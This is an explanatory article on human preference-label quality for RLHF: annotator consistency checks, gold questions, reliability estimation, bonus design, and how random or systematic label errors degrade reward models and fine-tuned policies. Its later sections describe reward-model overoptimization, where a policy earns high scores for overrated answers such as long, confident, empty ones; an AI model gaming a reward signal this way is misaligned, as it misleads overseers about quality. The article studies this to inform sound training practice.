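The formula for two annotators also applies to one person labeling on two occasions. If each label matched the person's own settled preference 80% of the time, the two labels would agree 68% of the time. The true instability may be lower, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a change.

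The sample is small, at 75 comparisons. Even if the comparisons are independent, the overall figure could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and chance could explain the gap between strong and slight preferences. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing their reward model and used only the strong ones.

High self-consistency does not show that an annotator is careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer will score 100%, and so will someone who always picks the answer on the left, unless the developer swaps the order on the repeat. Annotators may also recognize a repeated pair and remember their choice. Low self-consistency also has several possible causes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the resulting errors can lean in one direction rather than cancel out.

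### Gold questions

Gold questions are pairs of responses for which the preferred answer was fixed in advance. An annotator's accuracy on them gives a direct estimate of how often the annotator is right, but only on pairs clear enough to have an agreed answer. An annotator can get all of them right and still be unreliable on difficult pairs. Annotators who share a bias with the person who fixed the answers will also get better scores.

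*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for a good gold question. The answer must be nearly certain, because a wrong choice between two responses of similar quality is weak evidence of carelessness. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will pay attention only when they recognize a test.

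To find such pairs cheaply, they use an existing reward model. If it gives answer A a probability P of being preferred, its certainty is

certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|

The reward model's certainty about a pair ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for full certainty. Liu and colleagues select the most certain pairs as gold questions and suggest that experts check them. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the reward model matched the existing label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. A match doesn't prove that the label is right, since a reward model trained on biased labels can be certain for the wrong reasons. For example, if the model favors long answers, the gold questions it selects may favor them too.

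They then tested the second requirement with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same two questions with an explicit instruction to select a particular response. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on the check.

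| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden questions separated the two groups better, as the theory predicted. But the gaps differed by only four points, which could easily be chance with 45 people in each condition. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment did not test whether gold questions predict quality on close pairs.

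Two questions are far too few to judge an individual annotator, because someone who guesses will pass both a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred questions, partly because annotators can learn to recognize a small set. Even with 50 questions, the measured score of someone who is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

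If three or more people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. With independent errors, and accuracies written p, each pair of annotators satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for Ana, so Ana's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. Two annotators would not be enough, because many combinations of accuracies could produce the same agreement figure.

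The Dawid–Skene method (1979) generalizes this to many annotators with different kinds of error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference labels of A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each label for each possible true preference. The table can show, for example, that someone labels too many pairs as ties.

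The calculation uses the current confusion matrices to estimate the true preference for every pair, then uses those estimates to update the matrices. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates put one annotator's accuracy at 90% and two others' at 60%. On one pair, with ties excluded, the first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B are equally likely to be better at the outset, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although a majority voted for B. In the next step, the first annotator gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair, and the other two get 0.2 each.

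Huang and colleagues give each annotator one reliability score, the average of three probabilities: that the annotator chooses the right label when answer A is better, when answer B is better, and when the two tie. This score can mislead, because someone who always identifies the better answer but never declares a tie scores only 0.67.

Some pairs are harder to label than others, but the Dawid–Skene method has no separate term for difficulty. A variant called GLAD adds one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability of a correct label as σ(α × β), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2.

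All these methods assume that annotators' errors are independent, given the true preference and any difficulty term. If Ana and Ben both favor long answers and Cleo does not, Ana and Ben will agree more often. The calculation will then raise their estimated reliability and lower Cleo's, even on pairs where Cleo is right. It also treats a minority taste as error. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates reliability from comparisons of emotional content, cautions that its scores are model estimates, not an independent measure of accuracy.

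### How many labels to inspect

Expert review is a common alternative. A senior annotator or researcher relabels part of an annotator's work, and the developer counts how many labels match. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many labels this check requires and compares it with a self-consistency check.

In its model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. Considering a pair carefully does not guarantee any particular answer. If 70% of people prefer A, a careful annotator picks A with probability 70%. In general,

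P(label is A) = η × p + (1 − η) / 2

where p is the share of people who prefer A. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time picks A in 66% of such cases, so a little carelessness is hard to see in the labels.

An expert's opinion helps less than one might expect, because the expert has preferences too. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

P(match with expert) = (1 + c × η) / 2, where c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (pₑ − 1/2)

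Here pₑ is the probability that the expert picks A, and the developer averages c over all the inspected pairs. If both probabilities are 70%, c is only 0.16. An annotator who is always careful then matches the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who flips coins.

For a self-consistency check, the annotator labels some pairs twice. The model allows even careful annotators to change their minds on a share δ/2 of pairs, which gives

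P(same label twice) = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

The population's average taste has no effect here, so close pairs don't cause a problem as long as each person's own choice is stable. The table applies both formulas to the task of distinguishing an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time. The numbers of pairs are approximate and based on a 5% risk of error in each direction.

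| Check | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 70–30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Expert, people split 90–10 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 440 |
| Repeat, careful people change 1% of labels | 99.0% | 89.2% | 50 |
| Repeat, careful people change 10% of labels | 90.0% | 82.0% | 200 |
| Repeat, careful people change 32% of labels | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,900 |

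The paper's own estimates for expert checks are more optimistic because they are lower limits for an ideal test, where the exact split of opinion on every pair is known. Even that test would need about 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four real datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo up to half of them. An expert with that much time could label the pairs directly, though someone would then have to check the expert's labels.

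The case for self-consistency depends heavily on δ. The paper's main simulations of bonuses set δ at 0.02, so that careful people change 1% of their labels, and its sensitivity tests go up to 10%. In the three-day retest, participants changed 32%. If they were all careful, the last row of the table applies, and an expert check on clear pairs would be much cheaper than a repeat check. But some may have been careless, and a repeat after an hour would probably show fewer changes. A developer should therefore measure how often trusted annotators change their minds before using repeat checks on everyone else.

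### Paying for quality

Inspection can also affect how much care annotators take if their pay depends on the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a contract in which the company sees only the results on n inspected pairs. The paper measures how much worse off the company is than if it could observe care directly.

Suppose the company checks 100 repeated pairs and pays a bonus for at least 90 matches. An annotator who expects 99 matches is almost certain to get the bonus, so taking slightly less care saves effort at almost no risk. The annotator keeps taking less care until the risk of missing the bonus outweighs the effort saved. Checking more pairs makes the results more precise, but it also lets the annotator aim closer to the threshold. Some risk of missing the bonus always remains, so annotators who dislike risk demand higher pay.

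A linear bonus pays every annotator the same fixed amount for each match, so annotators gain nothing by aiming just above a threshold. Averaging over more pairs also makes the payment steadily more predictable.

The company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n with a linear one, where n is the number of inspected pairs. Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 3.9 with the pass-or-fail bonus and 10 with the linear one. The paper proves that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate. The result depends on annotators being able to adjust their care gradually. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that pass-or-fail bonuses do best when people can choose among only a few levels of effort, because people then can't reduce their effort slightly.

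Liu and colleagues point out that a company paying pass-or-fail bonuses can use the threshold to keep an annotator's care within a chosen distance of a target, while a linear bonus offers no such guarantee.

The evidence for linear bonuses consists of proofs and simulations with assumed values for money and effort. The Prolific experiment paid everyone a pass-or-fail bonus, so it did not compare linear bonuses with pass-or-fail ones. The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Under either scheme, someone paid for self-consistency could instead follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. That would earn the full bonus with almost no effort and turn random error into systematic error.

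## What label errors do to the reward model

Checks and bonuses reduce the number of wrong labels but don't remove them all, so every reward model trains on some. The damage depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Take a pair on which annotators would choose answer A with probability p if they never slipped, and let a slip reverse each label with probability ε (the flip rate). A label can name A because the annotator preferred A and didn't slip, or because the annotator preferred B and did:

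observed preference = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

If 20% of labels are flipped, a response A that 90% of people prefer to B receives only 74% of the labels (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9). The Bradley–Terry model converts a probability p into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Even if everyone prefers A, it receives only 80% of the labels, so the gap cannot exceed 1.39.

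Label errors preserve the order of two answers as long as the flip rate is below 50%, because the observed preference is then above 50% whenever the true preference is. But they distort the distances between answers, shrinking large gaps more than small ones. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the true gap between A and C is 4.39, the sum of the two smaller gaps. With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps from A to B and from B to C each appear as 1.05, but the gap from A to C appears as 1.34. No three scores can match all of these gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

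Flips also make each label less informative. To learn a score gap as precisely as with clean labels, a developer needs more labels by a factor of

q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p)]

where q is the observed preference. For a near-tie, p and q are both about 50%, and the factor is 1 / (1 − 2ε)². It is larger for a clear pair, because clean labels would have been almost unanimous.

| Flip rate | How a 90% preference appears | Score gap | Labels needed, near-tie | Labels needed, 90% pair |
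|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× | 5.9× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× | 16× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× | 68× |

These factors assume that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives a loss function that makes this correction, puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. Random error at those rates is expensive but manageable.

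*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested random error with 300,000 simulated labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The results still followed the scaling trend found with noiseless labels, though less tightly, and the paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. This kind of error is the easiest for a reward model to handle, because the formula puts most of the reversals on nearly tied pairs, where the training loss already accounts for them.

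### Systematic error survives any number of labels

A shared taste among annotators changes the score gap itself. If response A is slightly better than response B, people who ignore length might choose A 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in A's favor. But if B is longer, and the actual annotators like length enough to add 1 point to its score, the gap becomes 0.59 in B's favor and they choose A only 36% of the time.

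With 1,000 labels on such pairs, the developer can measure that 36% to within about 3 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin of error falls to 0.3 points. The extra labels make it more certain that the reward model will wrongly score B higher.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by answer length, which created a bias towards short answers. They used DPO and two variants meant to tolerate wrong labels better, the earlier Dr. DPO and their own GAPO. The table shows how often the score implied by the policy ranked the test pairs correctly.

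| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

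Length-based flips did more harm than random flips for all three methods at every flip rate. Plain DPO lost more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 40% flipped at random. That drop may be partly luck, since DPO did better at 20% than at 10% and the other two methods lost only about 4 points at 10%. Dr. DPO's result is harder to dismiss, because with 40% of labels flipped by length it scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned a rule that favored the wrong responses.

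### Errors that depend on the pair

Real annotation errors are rarely spread evenly across a dataset. Annotators make more mistakes on answers that are close in quality, on long answers and on subjects they don't know, and an average flip rate doesn't show these differences.

In a hypothetical dataset, half the pairs are close and half are clear, with a flip rate of 40% on the close pairs and 5% on the clear ones. A close pair with a true preference of 65% appears in the labels as 53%, and its score gap falls by about 80%, from 0.62 to 0.12. A clear pair with a true preference of 95% appears as 90.5%, and its gap falls by only 23%. Although the average flip rate is 22.5%, the reward model loses most of what it could have learned about subtle differences and much less about obvious ones. As models improve, their answers contain fewer obvious faults, so subtle differences matter more.

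Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested a harsher version of this on all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs, then counted how often the smaller model's choices on test pairs differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. Its choices differed 40% of the time when the reversed pairs were those with the smallest score margins, 23% when they were those with the largest, and 20% when they were picked at random.

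This result is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient than a wrong label on a close one. Wu attributes it to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. The test also overstates the damage that tired or puzzled annotators would do. People who guess on close pairs get about half of them wrong, but Wu reversed every one, which consistently trains the reward model to prefer the worse response.

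Errors tied to visible features may also be hard to find. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several kinds in robot-control tasks, including errors that depend on how similar two movements are and on how much they differ in quality. Existing label-cleaning methods had difficulty detecting them, probably because such methods tend to flag labels that contradict the model's predictions. If an error follows a pattern, the model can learn it, and its predictions then match the wrong labels.

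### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which they set aside before training. These come from the same annotators, so they contain the same kinds of error. If the errors are random, the formula for flipped preferences also applies to accuracy:

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

If 20% of the test labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores only 80%. The flips also make improvements look smaller. If a new model raises true accuracy from 75% to 85%, measured accuracy rises only from 65% to 71%.

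A measured score means little without an estimate of the flip rate in the test labels. Before Cho and colleagues added any flips, GAPO scored 66.8% on HH-RLHF, which looks mediocre. If 20% of the test labels were wrong at random, its true accuracy would be 78%. If 30% were wrong, it would be 92%, and most of the gap between the measured score and 100% would come from wrong test labels.

Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because a reward model can learn to reproduce them in held-out data. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, all because annotators predictably chose a longer but inferior answer. A reward model that has learned this habit perfectly will score 100% on the held-out labels, while one that always picks the better answer will score 80%. A developer who keeps the model with the highest held-out accuracy would keep the biased one.

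Real disagreement limits accuracy too. If people split 70–30 on a pair, no reward model can match more than 70% of individual labels on it, even if nobody made a mistake.

Testing on pairs whose better answer does not depend on the same annotators can avoid some of this. RewardBench and RM-Bench are public benchmarks of this kind, and they report separate scores for areas such as chat and safety. Their pairs can also contain errors, but there is no particular reason to expect those errors to match the ones in the training labels.

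### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

Wu also reversed 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the training labels at random and tested every reward model on the same 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. At 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of labels were reversed and fell to chance at 50%.

The average score margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. According to a fitted curve, it halves when 16% of labels are reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This roughly matches the calculated effect of random flips, which halve the margin at a flip rate of 25% for a near-tie and 19% for a pair where one answer is preferred 90% of the time. The models also became less confident. Confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none when half the labels were reversed, and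 confident wrong predictions did not increase.

Random label errors can also strengthen a reward model's existing bias toward longer answers, an effect that the simple formula leaves out. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to a still modest 0.29 with 30% reversed. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may rely on it more when wrong labels obscure subtler signs of quality.

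A developer could easily overlook a 0.9-point drop, and results from the developer's own test would be even less clear. If the same annotators labeled the test set, more carelessness would flip some of those labels too. Measured accuracy would then fall mainly because the test had become less reliable. With a further 10% of test labels flipped, a reward model that had scored 65% would score 62% even if it had not changed.

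In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on the graded labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to 3. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random points on the scale and measured the model's performance on RewardBench.

A random label can still be right, because three of the seven points on the scale favor the right answer, three favor the wrong one and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels with random ones therefore makes about 21% of all labels favor the wrong answer, if the originals were right and none were ties. The second column of the table gives this share.

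| Labels replaced | Pointing the wrong way | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

When half the labels were random, the average score fell from 0.843 to 0.757. The safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while reasoning lost 18 points and hard chat lost 9. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal, which fits the arithmetic because a pair with a large true gap can lose much of it and still be ranked correctly. The base model's earlier training may also have helped it recognise harmful answers, but it still needed some informative labels, since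 the safety score dropped to chance when all of them were random.

The reasoning scores are erratic. They rose again with 75% random labels, and a model trained entirely on random labels still scored 0.668, so part of that score does not depend on the labels. On RM-Bench the damage was smaller, with the average falling from 0.654 to 0.629 when half the labels were random. The safety score there also stayed high, at 0.826 compared with 0.873.

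A second test moved labels one point up or down the scale with equal probability. Even when every label moved, the RewardBench average was 0.846. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise", but the shifts are random and cannot turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The test therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise judgments of how much better an answer is, but not that it can tolerate a shared bias. The average was lower, at 0.808, when only 75% of labels moved, which gives a sense of how much results vary between runs. Given that variation, the fall to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random could be chance, while the fall to 0.757 is probably real.

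*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a little random error can even help. Its reward model, which judges answers against written rubrics, reached a higher peak on RewardBench with 10–20% of labels flipped than with none. The paper attributes this to mild noise discouraging shortcuts, which is the opposite of what Wu found for length. A run's peak score also depends partly on luck, so this is weak evidence for leaving errors in. With 50% of labels flipped, the labels contain no information, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fell to chance. The rubric-based model did much better, but its remaining accuracy came from something other than the labels.

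### How many labels in public datasets are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label error rates for five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data, and flags the label if a high-confidence prediction contradicts it. The estimated error rate is the share of labels flagged.

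| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels checked | Flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The reported error rate for HH-RLHF is more than ten times that for HelpSteer, but the two figures measure different things. Pan and colleagues use a method that labels single answers as good or bad. That suits HelpSteer, where annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and the researchers split the ratings into high and low. HH-RLHF contains only comparisons between answers. Its 321,600 labels are exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that each answer was entered separately as "chosen"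 or "rejected".

A classifier that sees one answer at a time can't reliably tell whether it was chosen, because that depends on the other answer. An average answer is correctly labeled "chosen" when paired with a bad one and "rejected" when paired with a good one. The classifier would make the same prediction both times, so it would contradict one of the two correct labels. The 39% is therefore not the share of pairs labeled in the wrong order, and the 3.6% for HelpSteer doesn't measure how well its annotators would have compared two answers.

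Other evidence still suggests that many HH-RLHF labels are unreliable. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people recruited online judged pairs from the dataset and matched the existing label 56.1% of the time. If they and the original annotators were equally accurate and made errors independently, each group was right about 67% of the time. That is close to the 68% implied by the mouse-tracking experiment, although both figures count differences in taste as mistakes.

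An older estimate uses reward models to check the labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the rejected answer. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The reply labeled as better is "That's a tough one", and the rejected reply is a paragraph of sensible advice, which the models scored almost 6 points higher.

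That label is almost certainly wrong, but many labels that differ from a reward model's prediction are correct. For example, a reward model might be right on 75% of pairs in a dataset where 20% of the labels are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, its prediction is right and the label wrong on 15% of pairs (0.75 × 0.2), while its prediction is wrong and the label right on 20% (0.25 × 0.8). Only 43% of the labels that differ from its predictions are wrong. Even if the model is right on 90% of pairs, almost a third of the labels that differ from its predictions are correct.

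To check their reward models, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and grouped them by how strongly the reward models favored the original label. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs where the models favored it most, 54.4% where they scored the two answers almost equally, and 16.4% where they most strongly favored the other answer. Extreme disagreement from the reward models is therefore a useful sign that a label may be wrong, but it isn't proof. GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias toward long, detailed answers, and would then both reject the labels of annotators who sensibly preferred a short one.

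The ten models were also trained on the same labels they were used to check, so they share any bias in those labels and are less likely to flag a wrong one. The models' own errors can therefore make the 25% figure too high, and the errors they share with the annotators can make it too low.

In simulated robot control, researchers can check human labels against a true reward, which the simulator can calculate for every movement. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, made this comparison on two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, both worse than chance.

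If these were ordinary random flips, a reward model would learn the order backwards, because at a flip rate of 60%, a true preference of 90% appears as 42%. Yet some policies trained on these labels performed well, including Yang and colleagues' own. People may have been judging something sensible that the reward formula doesn't measure, such as how smoothly the hand moved. The policies may also have learned mostly from the recorded movements and needed little from the labels. Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise and blame them for limiting their method's performance, but a formula written by a programmer is also only one view of what makes a movement good.

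## What label errors do to the fine-tuned model

Accuracy tests check a reward model on ordinary answers, but fine-tuning makes the highest-scoring answers more common, and those are unusual. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training pushes harder toward high scores, overrating accounts for more of the top answers' scores.

### Choosing the best of n answers

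Best-of-n sampling shows the problem without any reinforcement learning. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the top scorer wins. Suppose real quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the real quality plus a random error of the same size. If both follow a bell curve, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the real quality behind a score:

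expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any score is error. The best of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77. A perfect reward model would choose an answer with an average quality of 2.51. Choosing from more answers still raises quality, but by less than it raises the score.

Errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated in one kind of answer. Suppose instead that the reward model scores 99 answers in 100 perfectly but overrates the remaining kind, perhaps long, confident answers with no content, giving them a score of 5 when their real quality is −2. Such an answer gets the highest score almost every time it appears.

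| Answers to choose from | Random error: score | Random error: quality | Concentrated error: score | Concentrated error: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With 10 answers to choose from, the concentrated error does slightly less harm than the random one. With 100, the highest-scoring answer is on average worse than one picked at random, although its score has more than doubled. A test on random pairs would reveal little of this problem, because only about 2% of the pairs would contain an overrated answer.

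Errors in the reward model's scores tend to be scattered when labels are flipped at random and concentrated when many annotators share a taste. A reward model can also score answers too highly if they are unlike any in its training data, even if every label was right.

### How overoptimization works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, measured this in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against each one, and tracked the policy's gold score during optimization.

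The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

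With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training on the same labels four times brought no gain, unlike collecting four times as many. These labels contained no errors. If the arithmetic of random flips applies here, a developer whose labels are 20% wrong would need about 5,600 comparisons on close pairs to match 2,000 error-free ones.

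Two other findings were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing drift from that model did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It only stopped training sooner, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

The labels had no errors, so the experiment shows that overoptimization can happen without bad labels. It cannot show the effect of a bias that human labelers share, because if the gold model had scored padded answers higher, padding would have counted as an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this gap between labels and real intent as the main limitation of their work.

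Later experiments reproduced the rise and fall in the gold score. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round of labeling and training, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that the scores from a standard Bradley–Terry reward model also diverged from the gold score as best-of-n selection became stronger.

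Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of scores from the two reward models, because a few extreme scores can steer training. Repeated rounds of labeling brought the average scores closer together, but the two distributions still drifted apart when the policy moved far from its starting point. A developer who checks only the average could miss this. Both studies use a model in place of human judges, so they confirm the shape of the 2022 curve but don't test it on people.

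### Training a policy on flipped labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately added wrong labels. They used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. For each task, they trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters on the existing human labels. A much smaller policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and they grouped these answers into four pairs for the gold model to label.

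They corrupted those labels in three ways. The first flipped each label with the same probability. The second picked the winner at random, with odds that depended on the gap in gold scores, so most errors fell on close pairs. The third added random error to each gold score before comparing. They then trained the policy with DPO and counted how often the gold model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's.

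The paper is best known for finding that 10 percentage points more noise can lower this win rate by 30 points, but losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only at noise rates above 40%. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy beat its starting point more than half the time. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) repeat the 30-point result in *When Human Preferences Flip* without saying at what noise rates it applies.

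The late collapse fits the way flipped labels shrink score gaps. Going from 10% to 20% flipped reduces a small gap from 80% to 60% of its true size, while going from 40% to 50% removes the last 20%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they flipped labels for simulated four-legged robots, whose performance dropped as the flip rate approached 50%.

The three kinds of error did about equal harm at equal rates. But none of them favored a feature such as length, so this result provides little evidence about systematic error.

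Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried two standard protections against learning from bad data. A stronger drift penalty generally did not help and sometimes made things worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did clear harm. The stronger penalty may have failed because random flips already hold the policy close to its starting point, and the penalty holds it closer still. In the exact solution to the DPO equations, scores appear only as r/β, so shrinking every gap between scores to 60% of its size has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.83.

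Dropping pairs with a small score gap helped against the two kinds of error that depend on the gap, even when it removed more than half the data, but it did not help against uniform flips. The filter used the gold model's scores, which a real developer does not have.

### Errors that depend on the answers

Xu and colleagues made the label flips depend on the content of each pair. They scored pairs on length, on how predictable the text was to a language model, and on how clearly the policy separated the two answers, then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on two datasets. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the trained model's answers against those of the starting model. The table shows the results for plain DPO.

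| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: ranking accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: ranking accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

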